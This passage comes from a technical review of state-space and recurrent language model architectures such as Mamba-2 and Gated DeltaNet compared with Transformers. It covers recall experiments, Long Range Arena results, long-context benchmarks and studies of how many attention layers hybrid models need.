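In multi-query associative recall with 512 pairs, widening Gated DeltaNet's keys from 64 to 256 dimensions raised accuracy from 51.5% to 90.9%. The test used eight times as many pairs as the models had seen in training, so accuracy depended on generalizing to more pairs as well as on storage.

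A larger state did not always help. KATA-M1 uses the full 64-dimensional key, while KATA-M2 splits each key into two halves and squares the overlap of each half separately. KATA-M1's state is about twice as large, but KATA-M2 recalled more identifiers (91.0% against 75.8% at 1,000 tokens). Ghriss and Chakraborty conclude that the two halves were easier to learn. Doubling Mamba-2's state in the test with 512 pairs lowered its accuracy from 17.3% to 6.6%. Models therefore use only part of the space in their states, and training seems to determine how much.

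### Does the signal to keep an item arrive too late?

Yarden and colleagues tested NVIDIA's pure Mamba-2 and Codestral-Mamba on the reversed phonebook, a task in which memory capacity should not be a problem. Each prompt named the target person twice and told the model to memorise that person's number, then listed the phonebook and asked for the number.

They then added a single word in front of the right entry:

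target Jane Doe: 3827954899

The word adds no information, since the prompt has already named Jane Doe, but it repeats that fact right next to the number. On long phonebooks, it more than doubled the accuracy of NVIDIA's model. Accuracy still fell as the phonebook grew, but much more slowly.

Yarden and colleagues used probes to find out where the unflagged version went wrong. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal numbers, and if it can predict a fact from them, the fact is present there in an accessible form. The researchers replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions and trained a probe on each layer's state to predict the target's profession. The probes succeeded more often, and from earlier layers onwards, when the entry carried the flag. This suggests that the unflagged model's main problem was failing to store the answer properly, rather than reading it out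 at the end.

Yarden and colleagues then looked at the step size Δₜ, which they call the gate. It should be large at the target's digits and small at everyone else's. With the flag, the gates separated the target's digits from the others earlier in the network and more clearly.

That is only a correlation, so the researchers changed the gates directly. They ran the same phonebook with and without the flag, then copied only the gate values at the target's ten digit tokens from the flagged version into the unflagged one. Accuracy rose almost to the flagged level. Copying the values in the other direction lowered the flagged version's accuracy to the unflagged level.

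Multiplying the original gates at the ten digits by a large enough constant made the model almost perfect, while a constant below one brought accuracy close to zero. The amount Mamba-2 writes to its state is ΔₜBₜxₜ, which grows in proportion to the gate, so a larger gate makes the number stand out more from the entries that follow. The experiment requires knowing the position of the correct answer, which a real application would not know, so it identifies a cause but does not provide a remedy.

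The model does not set large gates by itself because a layer can do so only after lower layers have added information about the question to the digit's vector. To see when that happens, Yarden and colleagues trained probes on each layer's vectors to tell the target's last digit from other people's last digits. With the flag, the distinction was clear within one or two layers, but without it the probes needed nearly ten layers to reach their best performance. The gates lagged several layers behind the vectors. Probes on the gates began to improve near the layer where the vectors first showed the distinction, and they improved gradually over roughly ten layers.

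The delay matters because much of the storing happens early. When the researchers replaced the gates in the first layer, then in the first two, and so on, most of the gain in accuracy came from the early and middle layers. In some of these layers, the token's vector already encoded that the digit was relevant, but the gates did not yet respond to that information.

This suggests two separate problems. In the earliest layers, the vector does not contain the information, so the gate could not use it with any weights. In somewhat later layers, a linear probe can read the information from the vector. The gate is also a linear function of the vector, followed by a simple rescaling, so different weights could make it respond there. Yarden and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the design itself or training, which mostly rewards predicting the next word from nearby text. Waleffe and colleagues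 suspected that extra training on phonebooks would help, and an experiment of that kind could help distinguish between these two causes.

Yarden's experiments show that state size does not explain all of Mamba's recall failures, but size still matters. When the question comes after the phonebook, the model has to store every entry because nothing yet indicates which one it will need. For a long enough list, the copying bound makes that impossible, even with better gates.

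The experiments also covered only two Mamba-2 models and one artificial task. They did not test Gated DeltaNet, which may have a similar delay because it too computes its erasing strength and decay from the current token. Another possible cause is how the layers read from their state. According to Yarden and colleagues, Bick, Xing and Gu traced recall in Transformers and SSMs to a few specialised heads, and found that SSMs performed one of the necessary steps less sharply.

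### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a new task from a few solved examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. It often relies on recall, since a model can answer a new question by finding a similar example and copying the pattern of its answer. That may be why five examples helped NVIDIA's Transformer much more than Mamba-2 on MMLU.

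Park and colleagues tested the ability in isolation. They trained small models from scratch, with similar numbers of parameters, on sequences of inputs and outputs of a function. Each sequence used a different function, so the models had to work it out from the examples.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear regression, including a version where few inputs matter | About equal |
| Imitating a small neural network | About equal |
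| Linear regression where 90% of examples are identical junk | Mamba better |
| Linear regression where half the examples are varied junk | Transformer better |
| Decision trees | Transformer better |
| Finding which two of ten inputs determine the output (sparse parity) | Mamba solves it; Transformer no better than guessing |
| Recalling random vectors | Transformer solves it; Mamba fails |

A model can do many of these tasks without keeping the examples. In linear regression with 20 inputs, the best estimate of the weights is (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X contains the example inputs and y their outputs. XᵀX and Xᵀy are running sums that together take only 230 distinct numbers, however many examples there are, so they suit a fixed-size state well. Random vectors can't be condensed this way, because no summary of 32 unrelated pairs is shorter than the pairs themselves. Decision trees probably fall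 in between, since one way to solve them is to look for earlier examples that ended at the same leaf.

Recurrence has its clearest advantage on sparse parity. Each input is a list of ten values, each either 1 or −1, and the output is the product of the values at two hidden positions. There are only 45 possible pairs, so a model can rule out pairs as the examples arrive. A two-layer Mamba learned to do this, while Transformers with up to 24 layers did no better than chance after a million training steps. A version of Mamba with S4's fixed matrices also succeeded, so the selective update does not explain the result. A Transformer with one Mamba block in front learned the task almost as quickly as Mamba did.

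Tests that resemble language give mixed results. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek et al., 2024) introduced RegBench, where each prompt contains strings from a new, randomly generated artificial language and the model has to continue with symbols that the language allows. After 15 passes through the training data, Park and colleagues' Mamba scored 69.4%, against 92.6% for the Transformer, a figure they took from the RegBench paper. After 120 passes, the scores were 87.8% and 98.9%, so Mamba only partly caught up. A model can do well on RegBench by finding earlier places where the same few symbols occurred and copying what came next, which again depends on recall.

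On GINC, another artificial language test, Mamba scored 87.1% and the Transformer 84.2%, but the uncertainty was larger than the difference. An LSTM, a recurrent network from the 1990s, scored higher than both, at 96.4%. Since Transformers generally learn from examples better than LSTMs on real language, GINC is weak evidence about real language models.

Results on real language tasks are also divided. *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) found that Mamba closely matched Transformers on both simple functions and language tasks. It also found signs that Mamba refines its answer step by step across its layers, as Transformers appear to do.

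A later theoretical paper, *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning* (2025), supports the view that Mamba has no general inability to learn from examples. It proves that a trained Mamba needs about as many examples in the prompt as a Transformer to learn functions whose output depends on only one direction in the input, and that Mamba's gating is a key reason. The proof uses a simplified model and assumes that the state forgets almost nothing. Like linear regression, this task lets the model combine many examples into a compact estimate, so the proof does not extend to tasks that require looking up one particular example.

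Waleffe and colleagues found the gap in a real language task with 8-billion-parameter models. On TREC, which tests whether a model can learn to sort questions by type from examples in the prompt, their pure Mamba-2 model scored 54% and their Transformer 68%. The prompts averaged 7,100 tokens, but both models had trained on 4,096-token sequences, so part of the difference may come from how well each design works on inputs longer than its training sequences.

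## Does being able to read a long input mean making use of it?

A model with a fixed-size state can accept input of any length, but its answers may depend on only a small part of that input. A model can also use its context well at the lengths it was trained on and still fail on longer texts, which is a failure of length generalisation.

### The Long Range Arena

The reputation of SSMs for handling long inputs began with *Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020), a common test for the many versions of attention designed to use less compute. It has six tasks with inputs of about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. The models were not pretrained, so each started from random weights and learned only from labelled examples. The table gives the accuracy of the paper's Transformer and of S4, from Gu and colleagues.

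| Task | What the model must do | Input length | Transformer | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | Evaluate nested operations, such as the maximum of a list | 2,000 | 36.4% | 59.6% |
| Text | Judge whether a film review is positive, from its characters | 4,000 | 64.3% | 86.8% |
| Retrieval | Decide whether two papers are linked by a citation | 2 × 4,000 | 57.5% | 90.9% |
| Image | Classify a small grey picture, pixel by pixel | 1,024 | 42.4% | 88.7% |
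| Pathfinder | Decide whether a dashed line joins two dots | 1,024 | 71.4% | 94.2% |
| Path-X | The same, in a larger picture | 16,384 | no better than guessing | 96.4% |

Path-X has by far the longest inputs. Each picture has 128 × 128 pixels and shows two dots among several dashed lines. The model receives the pixels row by row as one sequence, so a pixel and the one directly below it are 128 steps apart. The standard Transformer and the ten more efficient variants that Tay and colleagues tested all failed on it. The S4 paper originally reported 88%, then 96.4% in a revised table. S5, a later SSM introduced in *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (Smith, Warrington and Linderman, 2022), reached 98.5%.

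If failure on Path-X counts as 50% accuracy, the Transformer averaged 53.7% over the six tasks and S4 averaged 86.1%. Many researchers cited this gap as a reason to look for alternatives to attention.

### How much of the gap came from training

The same Transformers were doing well on long texts in practice, and Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, asked why they scored poorly on the benchmark. They suspected that the ban on pretraining was the cause. Before training a model on the labels, they trained it to fill in hidden parts of the task's own training inputs (half the pixels of a picture, or 15% of the characters of a text) or to predict the next token, which required no new data.

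With the model sizes that Tay and colleagues used, pretraining raised the Transformer's average from 53.7% to about 81%. Amos and colleagues then tried larger Transformers with rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so how well they match depends on the distance between the tokens. These models averaged 74.3% without pretraining and 86.2% with it. S4 gained less than a point on average, so its lead shrank from 32 points to less than one. Of the 32 points the Transformer gained, about 20 came from the larger model and better position encoding, and 12 from pretraining.

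Longer training does not explain the gain from pretraining. Amos and colleagues trained the models without pretraining until they stopped improving, and the pretrained models kept their advantage when both kinds had the same amount of computation. Pretraining also helped on ListOps, which is more surprising because the numbers are random and a model can rarely work out a hidden one. This training may have taught the model how the brackets and operations fit together.

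Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena*, closed most of the gap without a separate pretraining phase. They randomly altered the training images, added easier examples to Pathfinder, and shuffled the numbers within ListOps operations where the order doesn't matter. On the text tasks, they trained the model to fill in hidden characters and predict the labels at the same time. The table compares the two studies. Miralles-González and colleagues lacked the computing power for Path-X, so their averages cover five tasks.

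| Study | Model | Ordinary training | Improved training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amos and colleagues, six tasks | Transformer, rotary positions | 74% | 86% |
| Amos and colleagues, six tasks | S4 | 86% | 87% |
| Miralles-González and colleagues, five tasks | Transformer, rotary positions | 65% | 86% |
| Miralles-González and colleagues, five tasks | S4 | 84% | 84% |

The original results mostly measured how much a model can learn from a small labelled dataset. S4 needs fewer examples because it starts with a useful preference for nearby tokens, which a Transformer has to learn from the data.

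S4 still led the Transformer by about four points on Path-X after pretraining (96.9% against 93.0%). To save computation, Amos and colleagues limited the Transformer's attention on this task, letting each block of 4,096 pixels attend only to itself and its neighbours. On a version with 65,536 pixels, the Transformer was too computationally demanding to run, and pretraining raised S4 from 67.8% to 87.1%.

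### How local the tasks are

Tay and colleagues had checked that their tasks needed distant information by measuring how far back a trained Transformer attended, which turned out to be a long way. But a Transformer can attend to distant tokens even when the task doesn't require them. Miralles-González and colleagues ran a stronger test by removing access to distant tokens. They trained convolutional models whose layers could combine each token only with its close neighbours, and compared them with MEGA, a hybrid of attention and a simple linear recurrence that had the best published average.

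| Task | 2 tokens to each side per layer | 30 tokens to each side per layer | MEGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 89.0% | 85.4% | 90.4% |
| Retrieval | 90.3% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Image | 46.6% | 83.6% | 90.4% |
| ListOps | 45.2% | 52.7% | 63.1% |
| Pathfinder | 51.8% | 72.3% | 96.0% |

The text models had four layers, each with a reach of two characters, so information could travel at most eight characters in each direction before the model combined all positions into one answer. That is far enough to recognise a word such as "awful", and counting such words is enough to classify many film reviews correctly. A model can therefore accept 4,000 characters and score 89% without relating one sentence to another.

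Pathfinder needs longer-range information. A six-layer model whose layers each see 30 tokens to either side can move information only 180 pixels, or fewer than six rows of the picture, and its accuracy was 24 points below MEGA's. Path-X also needs long-range information, so it is probably the benchmark's best evidence of long-range ability. Both S4 and a pretrained Transformer can do it.

The locality also helps to explain why S4 did so well on the other tasks. S4's weights generally shrink with distance, which suits problems with local answers. With the improved training, a convolution that could learn any weight for any distance averaged 86.0%, against 84.2% for S4, so S4's special structure was no longer needed. In *Viewing Transformers Through the Lens of Long Convolutions Layers*, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) built a preference for smooth and local patterns into attention, which also narrowed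 the gap.

### A million letters of DNA

Gu and Dao offered a DNA result as evidence of Mamba's long-range ability. They trained models to predict the next letter of the human genome on sequences of 1,024 to 1,048,576 letters, keeping the total number of training tokens the same at every length. Mamba improved with length, while its only competitor, a version of Hyena called HyenaDNA, got worse. The models had only about 1.4 million parameters.

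A model's average score can improve on longer sequences partly because a smaller share of its predictions are short of context. Suppose a model uses only the last 1,000 letters of DNA. In sequences of 1,024 letters, nearly all its predictions have less context than it could use, but in sequences of 16,384 letters only 6% do, so its average improves even though it ignores everything further back. Beyond 262,144 letters, less than 0.4% of predictions are short of context, so this effect almost vanishes. Gains between there and a million letters are therefore better evidence that Mamba uses distant DNA, though the long-sequence models also trained on shorter sequences first, in stages, which could have helped.

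Only a separate experiment, on sequences of 1,024 letters, included a Transformer. In that experiment, Mamba matched the largest Transformer using a third to a quarter as many parameters. The experiments therefore can't show whether attention would have used a million letters better or worse than Mamba.

Gu and Dao also had models classify stretches of DNA as human, chimpanzee, gorilla, orangutan or bonobo. Random guessing scores 20%.

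| Model | 1,024 letters | 16,384 | 65,536 | 262,144 | 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyenaDNA, 1.4M parameters | 28.0% | 41.2% | 42.2% | 31.1% | 54.9% |
| Mamba, 1.4M parameters | 31.5% | 27.7% | 40.7% | 42.4% | 71.7% |
| Mamba, 7M parameters | 30.0% | 31.5% | 43.7% | 56.6% | 81.3% |

The jump at a million letters reflects real use of a long input. These species share about 99% of their DNA, so 1,024 letters contain roughly ten informative differences and a million contain about 10,000. A model can add up many weak hints in a running total, which takes little room in its state. The task is much weaker evidence about whether Mamba could report one particular stretch it had read earlier. *HybriDNA* (2025), a later DNA model, combines Mamba-2 with attention.

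The paper's results on sound also lack a comparison with a Transformer. On piano recordings of up to a minute, or 960,000 samples, Mamba predicted the next sample better than an S4-based model, and its lead grew with length. In a smaller test on raw sound, though, replacing Mamba's selective layer with S4's fixed one gave better predictions, probably because sound changes smoothly and is sampled at regular intervals.

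### What the language benchmarks test

Researchers have built text benchmarks whose answers are meant to depend on distant information. One is RULER, the hidden-item test on which a few decoys sharply lowered the score of NVIDIA's pure Mamba-2. It also has versions that require the model to return several items, or all the values assigned to one label. A high score on the simplest version, which hides one item, is weak evidence that a model kept anything else from the input, even at 100,000 tokens.

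BABILong scatters short facts, such as who went to which room and who picked up what, through long passages of book text. Its questions may require a model to combine two or three facts or count objects. HELMET's tasks are closer to everyday use and include answering questions about long documents, summarising them and learning from many examples in the prompt. LongBench also has a mix of tasks, including summarisation, code completion and question answering.

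Mishra and colleagues ran two of these benchmarks on the models they had trained with 4,096-token sequences, at 410 million and 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Type | BABILong, 7B | LongBench, 410M | LongBench, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Attention | 42.2% | 8.1 | 11.2 |
| Mamba-2 | Pure | 35.0% | 14.3 | 22.5 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Pure | 41.6% | 17.3 | 25.0 |

The BABILong averages look fairly good only because many of its questions have few possible answers. On questions that need a single fact from the text, the Transformer scored 7.3%, Gated DeltaNet 3.9% and Mamba-2 2.0%. On questions about relative position, the Transformer and Mamba-2 both scored 51.95%, which suggests that they gave the same answer every time. Gated DeltaNet's average came close to the Transformer's because it scored 95.4% on counting, where the Transformer scored 48.8%. Counting needs only a running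 total, as does telling apes apart by their DNA. Without counting, Gated DeltaNet averages 38.6% and the Transformer 41.9%.

The LongBench scores are low too, but the pure models are clearly ahead, apparently because the Transformer broke down when the prompt was longer than its training sequences. On an ordinary test of trivia questions, the 7B Transformer scored 62.2% and Mamba-2 65.0%. On LongBench's version, which has much longer prompts, the Transformer scored 11.4 and Mamba-2 59.7.

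### Beyond the training length

Gu and Dao had seen this failure on a small scale in their pattern-repeating test. Mamba, trained on sequences of 256 tokens, passed at every length up to a million. The best of their Transformers, which used a position encoding designed for longer inputs, scored 99.6% at 512 tokens, 67.6% at 1,024 and 7.0% at 4,096, where it did about as well as guessing among the 16 symbols. H3 and Hyena, which also do without attention, scored below 45% at 1,024 tokens, so leaving out attention was not enough by itself to prevent the failure.

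*Fixed State, Long Reach*, a September 2026 study by researchers at Mila, Concordia University and ServiceNow, provides the best recent evidence for SSMs on this point. It concerns block-diffusion language models, which write one block of tokens at a time (32 tokens here). Each block starts fully hidden, and the model reveals a few tokens in each of several passes. Its memory of finished blocks can be either a KV cache or a Mamba state.

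The researchers trained three models with about 3 billion parameters on the same 300 billion tokens, in sequences of 1,024. One used attention in all 28 layers, one used Mamba-2 in all 28, and the hybrid had five attention layers and 23 Mamba-2 layers. They hid a short key at one of five depths in a long text and asked each model for it, with 100 trials at each length. In the table, "rescaled" means they slowed the rotation in the position encoding, so positions far beyond 1,024 produce angles closer to those the model saw in training.

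| Text length | Attention | Attention, rescaled | Hybrid | Hybrid, rescaled | Mamba-2, pure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (training length) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.0% |
| 2,000 | 12.3% | 12.3% | 53.4% | 53.4% | 75.7% |
| 4,000 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 37.9% | 37.9% | 32.3% |
| 8,000 | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 26.1% | 23.6% |
| 16,000 | 0% | 0% | 2.3% | 14.3% | 22.3% |

The attention model's accuracy fell sharply once the text was twice as long as in training. Even when the key was right next to the question, the model found it only 53% of the time in texts of 2,000 tokens and 9% of the time in texts of 4,000. The researchers attribute this to positions that did not occur in the attention model's training, whereas Mamba's update does not use positions and works the same way at every step.

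Mamba's success on long inputs comes mostly from remembering recent text. At 16,000 tokens, it found 99% of the keys placed at the very end, which made up a fifth of the trials, but averaged only about 3% at the other four depths, for an overall accuracy of 22.3%. In texts of 2,000 tokens, it found 86% of keys about 1,000 tokens before the end and 26% of those about 2,000 tokens before it. In texts of 4,000 tokens, it found 49% and 5% at the same distances. Its useful range was therefore one or two thousand tokens, close to the length it had trained on, although it could run on 256,000 tokens at constant speed using 7.5 GB of memory.

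The results on LongBench were similar. Each document was shortened to a given length by cutting out its middle, so a longer limit gave the model more of the document. When the limit rose from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, Mamba's score fell from 11.2 to 10.2, the hybrid's from 10.8 to 9.1, and attention's from 7.1 to 3.6. The extra text did not help Mamba, but it did less harm to Mamba than to the other two.

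Rescaling left attention's needle scores unchanged and raised its LongBench score at 16,000 tokens only from 3.6 to 4.8. It helped the hybrid find needles at 16,000 tokens, but lowered its LongBench score there from 9.1 to 8.1. At 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, every rescaled score was identical to the original, so the rescaling probably took effect only on longer texts, after attention had already failed. This is a weak test of what attention can do, because developers usually extend a Transformer's range by training it further on long texts. UltraLLaDA, another diffusion model with attention, reached 128,000 tokens that way. The study shows that Mamba degrades more gradually than attention without such training, but not that it would perform better after it.

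Mamba scored slightly lower than attention on ordinary benchmarks. Over eight tests of common sense and science, attention averaged 43.4%, the hybrid 43.2% and Mamba 42.1%. The largest gaps were on science questions, where Mamba scored 77.8% and attention 82.9%, and on yes-or-no questions about a passage, where Mamba scored 58.1% and attention 61.6%. Mamba's loss on unseen text was also 0.03 higher than attention's, or about 3% in perplexity. Mamba had 13% more parameters than the attention model and the hybrid had 11% more, so both might have done slightly worse against it at equal size.

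### When the state overflows

Mishra and colleagues call it overwriting when a text contains more associations than a state can hold. They tested the effect of state size with their own design, M²RNN, which has a fixed-size state like the linear recurrent models but applies a nonlinear function at each step. They made the state four times as large while keeping the model at about 410 million parameters. The average score on six tests of finding answers in real text rose from 19.8% to 25.9%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 24.2 to 23.0.

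A larger state only partly solves the problem, because a model must also learn to discard old information. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) argues that if the training texts are too short to fill the state, the model can do well on them without discarding anything. On longer texts, old and new information then interfere until the output breaks down. If this is right, a larger state needs longer training texts, and the length of text a model can handle reliably depends on its training as well as its state's capacity.

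Another remedy changes how the model processes a long text without changing the model itself. Ben-Kish and colleagues (2025) split the text into chunks short enough for the state, had the model process each chunk separately with the question, and continued from the chunk that gave the most confident answer. This raised the LongBench scores of several recurrent models, so part of their weakness on long texts came from putting too much text into one state. Computation still grows linearly with length, and the server can process the chunks in parallel.

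Reading a document in chunks works best when the answer lies in one place. If a contract defines a term on page 3 and uses it on page 90, no single chunk contains both passages, and the model can't connect them unless it carries information from one chunk to the next. A model that reads this way processes the whole document but bases its answer on only a small part of it.

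## How much attention must be added back to close the gap?

In NVIDIA's phonebook test, four attention layers were enough to give a hybrid the recall that the pure Mamba-2 model lacked. Later experiments that varied the share of attention layers suggest that a quarter is usually enough to match or beat a Transformer, and that even one layer in thirteen makes a difference.

### Varying the share of attention

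In *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, Bae, Acun and colleagues at Meta (2026) trained models of about a billion parameters on the same 60 billion tokens, changing only the mix of attention and Mamba-2 layers. A Mamba-2 layer has more parameters than an attention layer, so the models with more Mamba-2 have fewer layers in total. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity on unseen web text (lower is better), and accuracy is the average over five benchmarks.

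| Attention layers | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 (Transformer) | 2.750 | 52.0% |
| 7 of 14 | 2.725 | 54.0% |
| 3 of 13 | 2.733 | 54.0% |
| 2 of 13 | 2.735 | 53.3% |
| 1 of 13 | 2.741 | 53.1% |
| 0 of 13 (pure Mamba-2) | 2.758 | 52.3% |

Every mixture of Mamba-2 and attention layers beat both pure designs. A single attention layer lowered the loss of pure Mamba-2 by 0.017, about half the 0.033 reduction from seven attention layers. All these differences are small, since even 0.033 is only about 3% in perplexity.

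The gap was much larger on tasks that depend on a document's details. Bae and colleagues fine-tuned several of their models on government report summarisation and two question-answering datasets. The models had used equal computation in pretraining, so the hybrids and the pure Mamba-2 model had trained on about 73 billion tokens and the Transformer on 60 billion.

| Task | Transformer | Pure Mamba-2 | Hybrid, 2 of 13 attention layers |
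|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 20.6 | 13.1 | 19.6 |
| TriviaQA | 51.9 | 36.5 | 51.7 |
| SQuAD | 54.7 | 55.6 | 54.9 |

Two attention layers closed 87% of the gap on summarisation and nearly all of it on TriviaQA. The same hybrid also did better than both the Transformer and pure Mamba-2 at finding a seven-digit number hidden in a long text. The models had trained on sequences of 8,000 tokens, and the Transformer's accuracy fell to almost zero beyond that length. Pure Mamba-2 struggled when the number was far from the end of the text. The hybrid kept finding the number in texts of up to about 12,000 tokens.

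Merrill and colleagues ran similar experiments, mostly with Gated DeltaNet, before they settled on the design of Olmo Hybrid. The table shows bits per byte of correct answers (lower is better), the same measure they used to compare pure models.

| Recurrent layer | Share of attention layers | 600M | 760M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Transformer) | all | 0.781 | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Gated DeltaNet | half | 0.787 | 0.724 | 0.674 |
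| Gated DeltaNet | a quarter | 0.754 | 0.717 | 0.669 |
| Gated DeltaNet | an eighth | 0.748 | 0.721 | 0.675 |
| Gated DeltaNet | none | 0.761 | 0.722 | 0.677 |
| Mamba-2 | a quarter | 0.772 | 0.732 | 0.698 |

Merrill and colleagues chose attention in a quarter of the layers as the best compromise across model sizes. The evidence for that share is weak, because each result comes from one training run and the runs vary. The model with attention in half its layers was worse than the Transformer at 600 million parameters and clearly better at 760 million, a swing larger than most of the differences between shares. Merrill and colleagues write that the exact ratio matters less than the decision to use a hybrid. At a billion parameters, the pure Gated DeltaNet already had a small lead over the Transformer, and adding attention layers increased that lead by only 0.008 bits.

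Moonshot AI's tests with Kimi Delta Attention gave a similar result. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, perplexity was 5.70 with full attention in an eighth of the layers, 5.65 with a quarter, 5.66 with half and 5.77 with all of them. Going from a quarter to half would double the KV cache without lowering perplexity.

Two groups tested Mamba-2 hybrids and got different results at a billion parameters. In the Olmo experiments, the hybrid beat the Transformer at smaller sizes but fell behind at a billion parameters (0.698 against 0.682). In Meta's experiments, the hybrid beat the Transformer at that size. Bae and colleagues cite recent findings that Mamba-2 outperforms Gated DeltaNet if two of its parameters start training with suitable random values, and say they initialised it this way. A difference in initialisation could explain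 the conflicting results, but so could the amount of training, since the Olmo models of that size trained on more than twice as many tokens.

The kind of recurrent layer can also matter when the share of attention stays the same. Mishra and colleagues replaced a single recurrent layer in a Gated DeltaNet hybrid with their nonlinear M²RNN layer and gained up to 8 points on LongBench. They used the nonlinear layer sparingly because it has to process text token by token during training.

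### Where the attention goes

Bae and colleagues also tried a single attention layer at different positions in the stack. It helped most in the middle and clearly hurt near the start. With more attention layers, putting one first made the model worse than either pure design. The early attention layers spread their weights almost evenly over all tokens, so they averaged the text instead of retrieving specific information. Bae and colleagues suspect that this averaging clashes with Mamba's preference for nearby tokens, but they did not test this.

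Merrill and colleagues compared attention in every fourth layer with attention clustered in the middle, plus one attention layer at the end. Regular spacing was better at six of seven sizes, by at most 0.010 bits, and tied at the other. Both layouts begin with recurrent layers, so the results fit Meta's advice.

A model can also run the two mechanisms side by side within a layer. Meta's version gives half of a layer's heads to attention and half to Mamba-2, then combines their outputs. Trained on the same 60 billion tokens, a model with two such layers among 11 ordinary Mamba-2 layers had a loss of 2.728 and an accuracy of 54.7%, against 2.735 and 53.3% for the hybrid with two full attention layers. Its KV cache and states together took 38 MiB for a text of 8,000 tokens, compared with 43 MiB for that hybrid and 256 MiB for the Transformer. In another experiment, Bae and colleagues made the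 weight of each half learnable. The trained model weighted Mamba-2 more heavily in the early layers and attention more heavily in the middle, which agrees with the placement tests.

These models are small by current standards. The largest in Meta's study had 3 billion parameters, and Bae and colleagues say the next step is to test longer training at larger sizes.

### Olmo Hybrid at 7 billion parameters

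The largest controlled test so far is Olmo Hybrid, which uses full attention in every fourth layer. During pretraining, it needed 35% fewer tokens than Olmo 3 7B to reach the same loss on web text, and 49% fewer to reach the same MMLU score. Both models then went through mid-training, a shorter phase on selected data with more maths, code and question answering.

| Test | Olmo 3, pretrained | Olmo Hybrid, pretrained | Olmo 3, mid-trained | Olmo Hybrid, mid-trained |
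|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Multiple choice, other | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| General question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.2 | 35.7 | 36.6 | 43.1 |
| BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) | 48.6 | 52.2 | 65.9 | 68.6 |
| LBPP (programming) | 6.3 | 2.9 | 17.8 | 17.7 |
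| DeepMind maths problems | 15.7 | 13.2 | 23.8 | 23.7 |

The comparison is cleaner before mid-training, when the hybrid lost on code, general question answering, LBPP and the DeepMind problems. After mid-training it led or tied on every evaluation, but by then the two models' training recipes differed. For the hybrid, Merrill and colleagues used the filtered data from the larger 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, doubled the batch size and merged two runs. Some of the later improvement may come from those changes.

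The averages include some tasks on which the hybrid did worse than Olmo 3. After training on long texts, the hybrid scored 67.4 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, against 72.8 for Olmo 3. On SQuAD it scored 92.1 against 93.6. These deficits are far smaller than Falcon Mamba's, but both tasks require a model to find details in the prompt.

The hybrid's lead did not carry over to competition mathematics. Merrill and colleagues put both models through most of Olmo 3's later training, which teaches a model to reason at length and follow instructions. At the end, Olmo Hybrid was 4.5 points ahead on MMLU, but it solved 10.2% of the 2025 AIME problems, against 20.4% for Olmo 3. On the 2024 problems, the scores were 10.1% and 23.5%. The deficit had been only two or three points after the first stage. Merrill and colleagues think that data adapted to the hybrid would help,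 since the training recipe was developed for a Transformer.

The hybrid model's scores fell sharply unless an optimisation that compiles the code was turned off, probably because compilation causes tiny numerical differences that accumulate in the recurrent state. At a context length of about 4,000 tokens, the compiled hybrid generated 3,077 tokens per second on eight accelerators, against 2,164 for Olmo 3. Without compilation it generated only 1,565, making it slower than Olmo 3. Keeping compilation on but storing the state with 32 bits per number gave scores similar to those without compilation, which suggests that better software can recover the speed.

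### How much of the long-context gain is architectural

On RULER, a benchmark that hides items in filler text, Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. To handle texts longer than those in pretraining, Olmo 3 used YaRN, which adjusts the rotation in the position encoding, while the released Olmo Hybrid used DroPE, which removes that encoding after mid-training. Merrill and colleagues also trained a version of the hybrid with YaRN.

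| Text length | Olmo 3, YaRN | Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | Olmo Hybrid, DroPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 95.8 | 92.8 | 92.2 |
| 8,000 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 89.8 |
| 16,000 | 83.2 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| 32,000 | 78.9 | 84.7 | 86.2 |
| 64,000 | 70.9 | 76.9 | 85.0 |

When both models use the same position method, the hybrid's lead at 64,000 tokens shrinks from 14.1 points to 6.0. The other 8.1 points come from DroPE. Merrill and colleagues argue that DroPE suits hybrids because recurrent layers already track token order, so the benefit may depend partly on the architecture. They don't report results for Olmo 3 with DroPE, which would settle this.

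Olmo 3 won only at 4,000 tokens, the one length at which all its layers had, in effect, full attention. Three quarters of its layers attend only to the latest 4,096 tokens, which covers the whole text at that length but only a sixteenth of it at 64,000. The experiment therefore compares recurrence with a sliding window as ways to use less compute in the layers between the full attention layers, and recurrence does better on long texts. It can't show whether a Transformer with full attention in every layer would also have lost.

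### Does the lead grow with size?

To find out whether the advantage would last, Merrill and colleagues fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from model size and training data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training data, while A and B measure how much limited model size and limited training data add to the loss. They trained each architecture at seven sizes, from 60 million to a billion parameters, and measured the loss at five amounts of data for each size.

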